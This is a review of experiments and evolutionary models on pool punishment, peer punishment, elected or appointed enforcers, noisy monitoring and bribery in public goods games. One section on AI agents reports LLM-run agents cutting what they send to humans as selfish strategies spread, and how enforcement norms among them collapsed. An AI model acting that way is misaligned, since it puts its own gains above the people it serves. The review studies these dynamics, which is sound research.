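*The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (Ohdaira, 2022) reduces the standing cost by making the fee depend on earnings. The fine stays the same, but punishers pay into the fund only when they earn less than the average of the players they are connected to, and they are more likely to pay the larger the gap is. A punisher who earns 1.5 while those players average 1.8 pays with a probability of 0.3/1.5, or 20%.

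Ohdaira simulated 1,000 players with four connections each and no second-order punishment. With an ordinary fund, players who contributed without paying into the fund took over almost completely. With the new rule, punishers outnumbered them, and average earnings were about the same as under peer punishment. On an irregular network, the advantage shrank, and there were about as many punishers as players who only contributed.

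This rule makes a fund behave more like peer punishment, since nobody pays while everyone contributes and earns the same. It may therefore lose some of the fund's other advantages, because a fund that collects nothing at such times gives opportunists no signal and can't identify second-order free riders by their unpaid fees. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* instead models a fund that keeps collecting fees but pays the money out as rewards when there is nobody to punish. This also made it easier for punishing institutions to evolve.

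### Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

All these models assume that successful strategies spread by imitation. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested how well such models describe agents that run on a language model. The agents grow hops or barley, trade with each other to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in more farms. Each agent follows a short written constitution, which it revises between rounds. Agents that invest more acquire more farms, so agents are under constant pressure to send less to humans.

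Agents whose constitution required only that they share soon lost out to selfish ones. Sharing lasted longer when agents also refused to trade with those who didn't share. It lasted longer still when they refused to trade with anyone who didn't apply the same restrictions, which is a form of second-order punishment. But sharing eventually collapsed in both cases, and more steeply under the stricter rule.

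Chassang's explanation is that strict enforcers do very badly once they are a minority, because they turn away most of their trading partners. Sharing lasted longest among agents that shared and enforced only when enough others were like them. This suggests that second-order punishment may be less stable among AI agents than in Sigmund and colleagues' model, where it lasts indefinitely if players rarely experiment. Chassang's test was also harder, because beer sent to humans does nothing for the agents, whereas contributions to a public good benefit the whole group.

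AI agents might also choose their rules by discussion, in which case they may never try punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, an evolutionary search for rules in a public goods game produced a rule telling agents to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. When agents deliberated about their rules instead, they never proposed punishment in 30 runs. The finding that a fund can arise without a central authority may therefore apply only to agents whose rules are selected by results.

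Unlike imitators, some agents may be able to look ahead. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that AI systems that plan would avoid building up penalties even if the first ones were light. Such agents would resemble Schoenmakers and colleagues' opportunists, and a visible fund would deter them before it had to fine anyone. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't show that current agents behave this way.

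Imitation in these models also happens one player at a time, while many AI agents may run on the same underlying model and change together when its developer updates it. In the example with a threshold of 61%, an update that turned 40% of the agents into free riders at once would make free riding the better strategy for the rest, which no sequence of isolated experiments would do.

In Sigmund and colleagues' model, the fund punishes without error. If it instead fined more than about 11% of payers by mistake in each round, taking 2.8 from each, payers' average income would drop from 1.3 to below 1, and they would do better to leave.

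Their model also leaves out antisocial punishment. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites models in which players can punish anyone, including contributors, and where punishment can then stop helping cooperation. In one such model, most antisocial punishers are players who stay out of the game and fine those who contribute. According to Ohdaira's literature review, García and Traulsen replied that punishing free riders can still succeed if players who stay out are isolated from the others. A market could try to isolate outsiders by giving them no power to penalize its members.

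The fund in these models runs automatically. No official decides whom to fine, keeps the money or sets the fee, although later models allow offenders to bribe punishers. If someone did control the fund in Sigmund and colleagues' example, the option to stay out would limit the abuse. Members earn 2 minus the fee, so they would leave if the fee rose from 0.7 to more than 1. If they could not leave, the fee could rise to 1.8 before free riding became the better choice, leaving members who paid it with 0.2.

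## Which system do people choose when they are offered both?

Sigmund and colleagues' model predicts that a fund will replace peer punishment only if it also fines those who don't pay into it. Players in the model only copy whoever earns more, but people may choose for other reasons, such as not wanting anyone to have the power to punish them. Several research teams have therefore let people choose the system they play under.

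### Will people choose punishment at all?

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment that Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. Seven groups of 12 people played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose one of two communities and played a public goods game with the others there. Members could pay to punish or reward each other in only one of the communities.

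Only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round. They initially earned an average of 38.1 tokens, compared with 44.4 in the other community, because they punished free riders so heavily. But contributions in the community without sanctions soon collapsed. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other one. By the last round, 93% of players had joined the community with sanctions, where they contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens. The few players left in the other community contributed nothing.

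About 63% of newcomers also punished others as soon as they arrived, although they could have left enforcement to the existing members. Punishing cost them little by then, because few free riders were left and many people shared the work. Towards the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who didn't.

In a later experiment in the thesis, a community that allowed only punishment did as well as the original one, while a community that allowed only rewards did poorly. People were less reluctant to join a community with punishment if they had seen the results of earlier groups.

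Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the replication criteria that the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, players who chose sanctions did not earn significantly more than the others. The early reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate, since more than half the players in every laboratory chose them in the first round.

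These results show that peer punishment can compete with no punishment, but players had no centralized system to choose.

### Peer punishment or a fund

Traulsen and colleagues made both systems available to eight groups of five people. In each round, players could stay out for €0.40 or join a public goods game and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. Before contributing, they decided whether to pay €0.50 into a fund, which the instructions called "police". Each free rider then lost €1 for every member who had paid. After seeing the contributions, players could also pay €0.50 per free rider to impose a further fine of €1. Contributors who didn't help to punish faced no fines in the first ten rounds, but faced the same fines as free riders in the next 15.

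During the first ten rounds, players used neither system much, though they used the fund slightly more than peer punishment. Once the fines for non-payers began, most groups adopted the fund. In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid into it 87.5% of the time on average, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

Choosing the fund made the groups poorer. In other groups that had only the fund, income fell by about a third, to roughly €0.51 a round, when the fines for non-payers began. If everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment, each player earns €1.05. Traulsen and colleagues conclude that these groups would have gained by switching from the fund to peer punishment.

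The title of their paper says that humans "prefer" pool punishment, but the players may have had no good alternative. Once one member pays into the fund, any other member who refuses saves €0.50 and loses at least €1, so paying is cheaper even for someone who would rather have no fund. The researchers describe the payers as "stably trapping each other". Every group also played first without fines for non-payers, so some of the change may reflect experience.

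Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, avoided this problem by running the systems as separate games, so a player who disliked the fund could play elsewhere without being fined. The researchers divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played for 50 rounds. Before each round, players either chose a game with no punishment, with peer punishment or with a fund, or stayed out.

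All three were versions of the Mutual Aid game. As in the evolutionary model, a player can give up 1 unit to have the other players share 3. Peer punishers paid 0.5 units to fine a free rider 1 unit. The fund charged each payer a fee of 0.5 units and fined each offender 1 unit per payer. In nine groups it fined only free riders, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who had not paid the fee.

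| | Fund ignores non-payers | Fund fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Players choosing peer punishment, first round | 56% | 55% |
| Players choosing peer punishment, last round | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
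| Decisions to contribute, over all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

Both sets of groups began with almost the same preferences, so their later differences came from what they experienced. Players who chose the game with the fund paid its fee in only 54 of 1,149 decisions when the fund did not fine non-payers, and in 3,155 of 3,174 when it did.

Players behaved much as the evolutionary models assume. They had only 15 seconds to choose their next game, and 71% of their 2,850 strategy changes were to a strategy that was earning more at the time. But peer punishment did better than the model predicts. Three groups kept it even though the alternative was a fund that fined non-payers. In six of the nine groups where the fund ignored non-payers, no system became established.

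The two systems also produced almost equal incomes, although the model predicts that players earn much less under the fund. In the nine groups where the fund fined non-payers, Zhang and colleagues found average incomes of 4.49 units under peer punishment and 4.46 under the fund, including the 3 units that everyone received each round. Players who chose peer punishment paid no standing fee, but they lost about as much through free riding and fines. Those who punished others earned 3.78 units, while contributors who did not punish earned 4.77. That gap of about 1 unit is twice the fund's fee, so a player willing to pay for enforcement earned more in the fund.

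### Why choose an authority that fines non-payers?

People often punish free riders but seldom punish contributors who fail to punish, so it seems odd that they would set up an authority to punish those contributors. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues studied this puzzle with a model and an experiment in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*.

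In the model, five players first decide whether to pay a tax. If at least one pays, an authority is set up that fines every free rider €1. Players learn whether the authority exists before they decide whether to contribute €0.50. Selfish players all contribute if it exists and give nothing if it doesn't, so each gains €1.05, before tax, from having the authority.

If the authority ignores non-payers, everyone wants it to exist but would rather have someone else pay. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. With *i* taxpayers, each pays €0.05 plus an equal share of €0.45. Suppose every player pays with probability *q*. A player is indifferent between paying and not paying when

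Σ C(4, *i*) *qⁱ* (1 − *q*)⁴⁻ⁱ [0.05 + 0.45/(1 + *i*)] = 1.05 (1 − *q*)⁴

where the sum runs over *i* = 0 to 4, the number of other players who pay, and C(4, *i*) counts the ways to choose them. The left side is the tax that the player can expect to pay. The right side is the expected loss from not paying, which is €1.05 times the chance that none of the other four pays either. The solution is *q* = 25.6%. The authority then exists in about 77% of rounds, and players earn €0.73 on average.

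If the authority also fines non-payers, players share a cost of €0.50 instead of €0.45. But everyone then pays, so the tax is only €0.15 each and players earn €0.90. Selfish players who look ahead should therefore choose the stricter authority, even if none of them would personally punish a non-payer.

Hilbe and colleagues tested this with 125 students in Kiel, in 25 groups of five. The students first tried both a lenient and a strict authority. In the second set of trial rounds, cooperation was 61% and average income was €0.63 under the lenient authority, compared with 97% and €0.86 under the strict one. The students then chose between the two for a final 15 rounds. In ten groups, each player chose again every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. In the other 15 groups, a secret ballot decided which authority the whole group would have for all 15 rounds.

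Twelve of the 15 groups with a ballot voted for the strict authority. Among players who chose individually, only 20% chose it in the first five rounds, rising to 55% in the last five, although all ten of their groups had earned more under it in the trial rounds. These players earned an average of €0.64 a round, compared with €0.86 in the groups with a ballot. In questionnaires, they said they had hoped everyone would eventually play fair without the need for punishment. Only one of the 25 groups did so for all 15 rounds, and it had chosen the lenient authority by ballot.

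The ballot may resolve the puzzle because a voter who supports the strict authority accepts a tax that everyone else must pay too, whereas a peer who punishes a non-punisher bears the cost alone. But the ballot was also binding for 15 rounds, which may have led players to think further ahead. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

### When the centre charges a fixed fee

Once a group has voted for a compulsory system, no member can refuse to pay for it, so there are no second-order free riders. Two voting experiments show that people may still reject such a system if it costs too much.

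Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, had 260 students in Copenhagen play a public goods game in groups of five. As in Zurich, players received 20 tokens a round, and the return was 0.4 per token contributed. After a first phase without sanctions, groups voted every four rounds between two of three options: no sanctions, peer punishment and a formal scheme. Under peer punishment, each token a player spent removed 4 from the player being punished. The formal scheme automatically fined players for every token they kept and charged each member a fixed fee per round.

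A player gains 0.6 by keeping a token, so a fine of 0.8 per token kept deters free riding and a fine of 0.4 does not. The researchers tested both fines, each with a fee of either 2 or 8 tokens. If everyone contributes, each player earns 40 tokens instead of 20, so the fees take 10% or 40% of the gain from cooperation. Selfish players should accept the deterrent scheme even at the higher fee, because it leaves them with 32 tokens instead of 20.

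Most groups chose peer punishment over the formal scheme. In the last vote, a majority of groups (57%) chose the formal scheme only when it combined the deterrent fine with the low fee. About a third chose it when it combined the deterrent fine with the high fee. The size of the fee influenced votes from the start, while the size of the fine became important only as players gained experience.

These groups had good reason to reject the high fee. People cooperate to some extent even without sanctions, so the expensive scheme brought almost no benefit over having none. Where the expensive deterrent scheme was on offer, members of groups without sanctions typically contributed a little over 11 tokens each and earned about 31. Members of groups under the deterrent fine contributed about 19 tokens each and earned 39 before the fee, but only 31 after it.

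Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, ran a similar experiment with 375 students at Brown University. Groups that chose the formal scheme also voted on whether to fine the tokens that players kept or the tokens they contributed, and at what rate. When the scheme had no fixed fee, groups chose it over peer punishment in 75 of 87 votes. When the fixed fee was 5 tokens per member each round, they chose it in 27 of 96.

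Peer punishment again compared well with the formal scheme. With practice, groups using it raised their average earnings from 31.1 to 36.6 tokens a round. A group that cooperated perfectly under the formal scheme would have kept 35 after the 5-token fee.

The formal scheme gave cooperative members some protection from antisocial ones. About 13% of individual votes were for fining contributions, and people who had punished high contributors under peer punishment were more likely to vote this way. But majorities chose to fine contributions only about 2% of the time, and then always set the rate at zero. Under peer punishment, any member can punish a contributor without anyone else's consent. In Copenhagen, people who had been punished despite contributing more than the median were more likely to vote for the formal scheme over peer punishment.

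The vote itself may explain some of peer punishment's success in these experiments. Markussen and colleagues compared four groups that had voted for peer punishment with six groups that had played under the same sequence of systems without a vote. The groups that had voted contributed 18.8 tokens and earned 35.6, while the others contributed 14.8 and earned 22.7. The differences were statistically significant despite the small number of groups. Members may infer from a vote for peer punishment that others intend to cooperate and to punish free riders.

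Retaliation could also make peer punishment less attractive. In the main versions of both experiments, players did not know who had punished them. Kamei and colleagues ran additional sessions in which players did know, and peer punishment remained popular and effective. But these sessions had no separate stage for retaliation, unlike the experiment by Nikiforakis in which cooperation broke down, so their results may understate the danger.

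### How much do the two conditions explain?

The next table compares the fee for centralized sanctioning with how often people chose it over peer punishment. It gives the fee as a share of what each player gains when everyone contributes instead of free riding, and includes only the deterrent version of the Copenhagen scheme.

| Experiment | Fee | Can members avoid paying? | Success of centralized sanctioning |
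|---|---|---|---|
| Kamei and colleagues, no fixed fee | 0% | No | 75 of 87 group votes |
| Markussen and colleagues, low fee | 10% | No | 57% of groups in the last vote |
| Kamei and colleagues, fixed fee | 25% | No | 27 of 96 group votes |
| Zhang and colleagues, fund ignores non-payers | 25% | Yes | 0 of 9 groups |
| Zhang and colleagues, fund fines non-payers | 25% | Only by leaving or accepting a fine | 6 of 9 groups |
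| Markussen and colleagues, high fee | 40% | No | About a third of groups in the last vote |
| Traulsen and colleagues, fund fines non-payers | 48% | Only by staying out or accepting a fine | Majority paid in 87.5% of the last ten rounds |

Second-order punishment explains the difference within the Vienna experiment, where the fee was the same in all groups, while the fee explains the difference at Brown, where nobody could avoid paying it. Neither factor explains why most groups accepted a 25% fee in Vienna but not at Brown.

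The most likely reason is that peer punishment worked better at Brown. Groups there were smaller, and each token spent on punishment took 4 from the target instead of 2. Under peer punishment, experienced groups at Brown achieved about 83% of the possible gain from cooperation, versus about 75% in Vienna. A fund or formal scheme that takes 25% of the gain leaves at most 75%, which is clearly worse than peer punishment at Brown and about equal to it in Vienna.

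People therefore tend to choose centralized sanctioning when everyone has to pay for it and the fee is smaller than what they would lose to free riding and fines under peer punishment. They keep peer punishment when it works well and centralized sanctioning is expensive. The groups studied by Traulsen and colleagues are the exception, because they paid for a fund that left them worse off. They had no separate peer-punishment game to move to, and staying out earned a player only €0.40, compared with €0.55 when everyone contributes and pays into the fund.

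This explanation also suggests that the choice would differ between societies. Copenhagen was among the cities where peer punishment worked best in Herrmann and colleagues' comparison, and groups there still chose the cheap deterrent scheme slightly more than half the time. In cities such as Athens and Riyadh, where peer punishment did not raise contributions, people might accept a much higher fee. None of these experiments tested that. In all of them, the central system also applied its rules automatically, so players never had to decide whether to trust the person in charge.

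## Does one designated enforcer punish better than a group of peers?

Replacing peer punishment with a central authority usually brings other changes, such as heavier penalties, fixed rules or a mandate from the members. Several experiments have held these constant and only moved the power to punish from many people to one. The single enforcer tends not to punish contributors, but this has not reliably made groups cooperate more.

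### The same powers in one person's hands

In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) had 240 students in Bonn play 30 rounds in fixed groups of five. Four members played the public goods game with the Zurich numbers (20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token). The fifth, chosen at random, received a share of the pot but could not contribute. In half the groups only this fifth member could punish, and in the other half only the four contributors could.

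Each punishment point took 3 tokens from its target. Among peers, it also cost the punisher and the fifth member 1 token each. A point from the enforcer also cost the enforcer 1 token and the other three contributors a third of a token each. Every point destroyed 5 tokens under both arrangements.

The researchers also varied how accurately players saw each other's contributions. Some groups saw the true amounts. In other groups, each displayed amount had a 75% or 50% chance of being correct, and was otherwise picked at random from the ten other possible amounts. The enforcer saw the same display as everyone else.

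When the display was 100% or 50% accurate, the two arrangements did not differ significantly in contributions, punishment or earnings. At 75%, peers punished more in the first 15 rounds and contributed more in the last 15, but earnings did not differ significantly in either half. With only eight groups per condition, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

Peers and enforcers differed in whom they punished. At every level of accuracy, peers punished members who seemed to have contributed more than the punishers themselves. Enforcers showed no significant tendency to punish above-average contributors. At 50% accuracy, however, they punished fairly indiscriminately, and eight enforcers are too few to show that antisocial punishment had disappeared.

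Fischer and colleagues review three earlier experiments that also chose the enforcer at random. In two of them, groups contributed more with peer punishment than with a single enforcer. In the third, contributions were similar, but peers spent more on punishment and ended up poorer. The results may be mixed partly because a group with one enforcer depends entirely on that person's willingness to punish, so some groups do much better than others.

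### Why sparing contributors did not raise cooperation

In Herrmann and colleagues' comparison of 16 cities, groups with more antisocial punishment contributed less, so removing it should raise contributions. But in Bonn, when players could see contributions accurately, most gave close to the maximum with either a single enforcer or peer punishment, which left little room for improvement.

Contributors also hardly reacted when their peers punished them. Members who had given more than average cut their next contribution by 1.0 token if nobody punished them and by 1.5 if somebody did, but the difference was not significant. Antisocial punishment wasted tokens here, but it did not turn contributors into free riders.

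Enforcers also did not influence low contributors more than peers did. When the display was accurate, punished low contributors raised their next contribution more than unpunished ones did, by 2.5 tokens under peer punishment and 2.3 under an enforcer.

Fischer and colleagues suggest two reasons why enforcers left high contributors alone. Enforcers could not contribute, so a generous member did not make them look selfish. They also had no punishment to retaliate for, because nobody could punish them. If this is right, the benefit depends on the enforcer not being a player in the game, and an enforcer who competed with the members might behave more like a peer.

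### What errors do to punishment

Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, calculate how much punishment it takes to deter free riding when the display is sometimes wrong. Suppose a group of four wants everyone to give all 20 tokens and punishes in proportion to the apparent shortfall. If the display is right with probability λ, their formula gives

punishment points per missing token = 2 / (11λ − 1)

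With perfect information this is 0.2, so someone who gives nothing receives 4 points and loses the 12 tokens gained by free riding. As accuracy falls, punishment must be harsher because free riders sometimes look like contributors. Full contributors also sometimes look like free riders. When the display is wrong about one, it shows an average contribution of 9 tokens, so the group punishes an apparent shortfall of 11.

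The next table applies the formula to the four-player example, in which each point costs the target 3 tokens and the punishing side 1.

| Accuracy of the display | Points for apparently giving nothing | Average loss per member when everyone contributes | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 31.0 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 3.0 | 29.0 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 9.8 | 22.2 |

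At 50% accuracy, the group would earn more without punishment. The Zurich partners contributed an average of 7.5 tokens without it, enough to earn 24.5. These figures are the same whether one person punishes or several, because a single enforcer who sees the same display as the peers makes the same mistakes. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011), ordinary peer punishment lowered earnings even in the long run when players saw contributions imperfectly.

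Slightly inaccurate information may make an enforcer more attractive. Nicklisch and colleagues let 300 people choose every four rounds between peer punishment, a single enforcer and no punishment. Peer punishment was the most popular choice when information was perfect. The three options attracted similar numbers when information was 90% accurate, and no punishment was the most popular when it was 50% accurate.

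At that level, members who contributed everything received 0.48 punishment points per round from peers and 0.27 from an enforcer. Some enforcers punished apparent high contributors less often than peers did. These enforcers attracted more members than either alternative when information was imperfect, but even they did not attract a majority when it was perfect.

At 100% and 90% accuracy, the enforcers in this experiment also fined free riders close to the minimum needed to deter them, while peers together fined them much more than necessary. But groups with peer punishment contributed more when information was perfect (18.4 tokens against 14.4), and their members earned more. Players chose their own system, so part of this gap may reflect differences between the players who chose each one.

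### Requiring several members to agree

A group could try to avoid mistakes by punishing only when several members agree. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested this with 252 people in groups of six, reshuffled every round. Players contributed all or nothing, and could pay 2 points to take 6 from another player. In half the sessions, each player had a separate 20% chance of seeing any given choice wrongly.

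Suppose three members of a group punish anyone they see free riding, and each misjudges what they see 20% of the time. If each can act alone, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will punish a contributor by mistake. If all three have to agree, this falls to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but the chance of punishing a free rider also falls, from 99% to 51%. The table compares each rule with rounds that had no punishment.

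| Members who must agree | Change in cooperation, no errors | Change in cooperation, with errors | Change in earnings, no errors | Change in earnings, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +42 points | +30 points | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| Two | +71 points | −3 points (not significant) | +12.6 | −2.6 |
| Three | +77 points | +4 points (not significant) | +16.9 | −1.3 |

Requiring a second member to agree to each punishment worked very well when everyone could see who had contributed, but failed when that information contained errors. Players were then less likely to propose punishing an apparent free rider than when they could act alone, even though a failed proposal cost them nothing. As a result, too few free riders received any punishment.

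*Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) reports a more favourable result. Punishment by majority vote raised both cooperation and earnings, with and without errors. The experiment also tested punishment by a single "dictator", and the paper concludes from the comparison that voting does better than peer punishment mainly because it curbs antisocial punishment.

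Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that an earlier version of that experiment was easier for voters. The same five people played together throughout, only 10% of observations were wrong, and the errors affected only contributors. Since voters always saw free riders correctly, they could agree more easily on whom to punish. Voting therefore seems to work when contributors are occasionally mistaken for free riders, but not when errors are frequent and also make free riders look like contributors.

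### How a group of equals can end up with one enforcer

In the experiments by Fischer and Nicklisch, the researchers appointed the enforcer. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players give away their power to punish, so that enforcers could emerge. The 350 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player started with a power of 1, meaning that a token spent on punishment took one token from the target. Before each round, players could transfer any part of this power to others.

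Peer punishment was very weak in this game. A free rider gained 14 tokens by keeping all 20, while a punisher could assign at most 10 points. A lone punisher with a power of 1 therefore could not deter free riding. If one other member handed over all their power, the punisher would have a power of 2 and could remove the 14 tokens with 7 points.

Contributions fell steadily in groups that could not transfer the power to punish, and rose slightly in groups that could. Members who had punished little were the most likely to give power away, mostly to people who had contributed or had punished free riders. The recipients then punished more and earned less than the rest of their group, so they were not using their power to enrich themselves. Contributions rose as soon as power became more concentrated, before the stronger punisher had acted.

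To test whether concentrated power alone explained this, Gross and colleagues copied the history of power in each of these groups onto a second group, whose members had no say in it. The enforcers in the second groups were equally powerful but had not been chosen for their record of punishing free riders, and contributions declined about as much as in groups with no power transfers.

Members who were free to choose an enforcer did not always choose well. Cooperation increased in 17 of the 27 groups that could transfer punishment power and decreased in the other ten. During the first two thirds of the game, both sets transferred similar amounts of power, but those where cooperation increased more often concentrated it in a member who reliably punished free riders.

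Groups can also settle on an enforcer without transferring anything. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), one member of each group of four could steal half of what the other three had. Any one of the three could pay to recover everyone's money. In some groups the cost was the same whichever member paid, and in others it was slightly lower for one of them. The researchers reshuffled the groups every round, so members could not develop a routine together.

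| | Thefts that someone acted on | Thefts that exactly one member acted on | Theft rate when caught thieves paid a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting pays, equal costs | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Acting pays, one member has lower costs | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| Acting loses money, equal costs | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| Acting loses money, one member has lower costs | 60% | 53% | 41% |

When one member could punish at a lower cost, the others mostly left punishment to that person. This left fewer thefts unpunished and, when punishing was profitable, reduced the money wasted by several members punishing at once. The member with the lowest cost punished even at a loss. A small, arbitrary advantage was therefore enough to solve much of the coordination problem. Such an advantage may help less where a group needs several punishers, since one was always enough here.

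### Elected enforcers and enforcers drawn by lot

Members may also respond differently to an enforcer they elected. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested this in Uganda with 1,543 members of 50 farmer associations, as described in Grossman's *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (2011). Groups of about ten farmers played six rounds. In each round they received 10 coins, worth about half a day's wage, and the researchers doubled whatever they put in a shared pot.

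Some groups had no enforcer. The others got one after two rounds, chosen either by lot or by secret ballot. The enforcer no longer contributed to the pot or received anything from it, but could spend a coin to take 3 from any player. Enforcers had the same powers whether they were chosen by lot or by ballot.

Over the last four rounds, groups with a randomly chosen enforcer contributed 15.0% more than groups without one, and groups with an elected enforcer contributed 25.4% more. Groups with an elected enforcer therefore contributed about 9% more than groups with a randomly chosen one. The gap was similar (8.8%) in the first round after the selection, before anyone had seen the enforcer punish.

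Grossman attributes the difference to legitimacy, meaning that people feel more obliged to obey someone they helped choose. Farmers tended to elect wealthier, better-educated men, but these characteristics did not predict how much a group contributed. The elected enforcers had also been less generous in the trial rounds, giving 3.5 coins in the second round, while those drawn by lot gave 5.0. Players punished by an elected enforcer raised their next contribution by almost 1 coin, compared with 0.57 coins under an enforcer drawn by lot.

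Elected enforcers may also have been somewhat stricter. Grossman compared pairs of enforcers who faced similar contributions and found that both types punished about the same number of people. But in the first round with punishment, the lowest contribution that elected enforcers left unpunished averaged 4.0 coins, compared with 2.9 for the others. This could explain part of the later difference, though not the immediate rise in contributions.

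Other experiments have not always found that elected enforcers do better than appointed ones. The Ugandan experiment also had no groups with peer punishment, so it cannot show whether an elected enforcer would outperform peers.

The enforcer's motives may affect legitimacy too. Ugandan enforcers lost a coin each time they punished, so nobody could suspect them of punishing for profit. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders were paid to punish, the people they punished contributed less to others. Raihani and Bshary cite an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders raised cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee.

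An enforcer can therefore help a group by deciding alone how much to punish, by staying out of feuds and by having the members' consent. None of these helps identify who broke the rules. The Ugandan enforcers saw every contribution accurately, and those in the two Bonn experiments knew no more than the members. A company that runs a digital market may have transaction records that individual traders cannot see, which would give it an advantage that these experiments deliberately excluded.

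## What happens when enforcers take bribes or abuse their power?

In the experiments and models discussed so far, nobody could bribe an enforcer to ignore violations. When bribes are possible, giving the enforcer more power can lower cooperation instead of raising it.

*Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) distinguishes collusive bribery, in which an offender pays to escape a deserved penalty, from harassment bribery, in which an official threatens someone who did nothing wrong and takes money to stop. Harassment bribery is possible only if the rules allow the official to punish people who cooperated.

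### The bribery game

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment published in 2017. In it, 274 participants recruited in Canada played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. In each round, every player received 10 points and the computer picked one player at random as leader. The leader could punish others with money from a fixed tax. Any tax left over was lost, so leaders saved no money by not punishing.

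In the bribery version, players could also give points directly to the leader. For each player, the leader then chose whether to accept the payment, punish the player or do nothing. A leader who accepted a player's payment could not also punish that player. The instructions described these actions in neutral language.

The researchers varied how much each player got back per point in the pot (0.3 or 0.6) and how much each tax point took from a punished player (1 or 3). A selfish leader prefers bribes at either return, because a point paid as a bribe earns the leader a full point and a point in the pot earns less. In the pot, the same point would have earned a group of five 1.5 or 3 points in total. In any public goods game, a leader who can threaten people into giving up points will earn more by keeping those points than by putting them in the pot.

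Allowing bribes cut contributions by an average of 25%, or 1.4 points per player per round. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones. Groups with stronger leaders contributed slightly more than groups with weaker leaders when bribery wasn't possible, but less when it was.

Muthukrishna and colleagues found that leaders were less greedy than their model predicted. Some still punished low contributors when they could have punished only those who didn't pay them. The team attributes this to norms that people brought with them. Leaders who had lived in more corrupt countries accepted more bribes.

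The team then tested two kinds of transparency. Under partial transparency, everyone saw what the leader had contributed. Under full transparency, they also saw an anonymous list of each player's contribution and bribe, and how the leader had responded. The table shows the team's estimates converted to approximate points out of 10.

| Return on contributions | Leader | Effect of allowing bribes | Further effect of partial transparency | Further effect of full transparency |
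|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Low | Strong | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| High | Weak | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| High | Strong | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

When returns were low, full transparency recovered almost all of the loss if leaders were strong, but had no effect if they were weak. With weak leaders, partial transparency made matters worse. The researchers suggest that players learned how little most leaders contributed and saw no reason to contribute more themselves. Publishing what people do can discourage bribery if they already disapprove of it, but otherwise it may only show them what others usually do.

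Players in this experiment could do little with what they learned, because they could not leave, vote or punish the leader. The leader also changed every round, so nobody had a reputation to protect. The experiment had no groups with peer punishment, so it doesn't show whether groups with a corrupt leader do worse than those.

### When offenders can pay off the fund

*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) adds bribery to Sigmund and colleagues' model, in which a fund that fines non-payers displaces peer punishment. The players who bribe the fund contribute nothing to the public good and pay 0.35, half the usual fee, to be exempt from its fines.

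In this version, contributors also get a share of their own contribution. If all five members of a group contribute and pay the fee, each earns 1.3. A member who switches to bribery receives 2.4 from the pot and keeps 2.05 after the bribe. A larger fine doesn't affect this player, who never pays it. It does affect peer punishers, who are fined for not paying into the punishment fund and are the only players who still penalize bribers. Raising the fine therefore drives out the players who could have stopped the bribery.

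The next table gives the long-run share of each strategy. The model in the last column also includes hybrid punishers, who pay into the fund and punish free riders directly.

| Strategy | Lenient fund | Harsh fund | Harsh fund, with hybrid punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute only | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Free ride | 2% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Stay out | 2% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Pool-punish | 1% | 35% | 1.3% |
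| Peer-punish | 93% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Bribe the fund | 1% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Hybrid | – | – | 96% |

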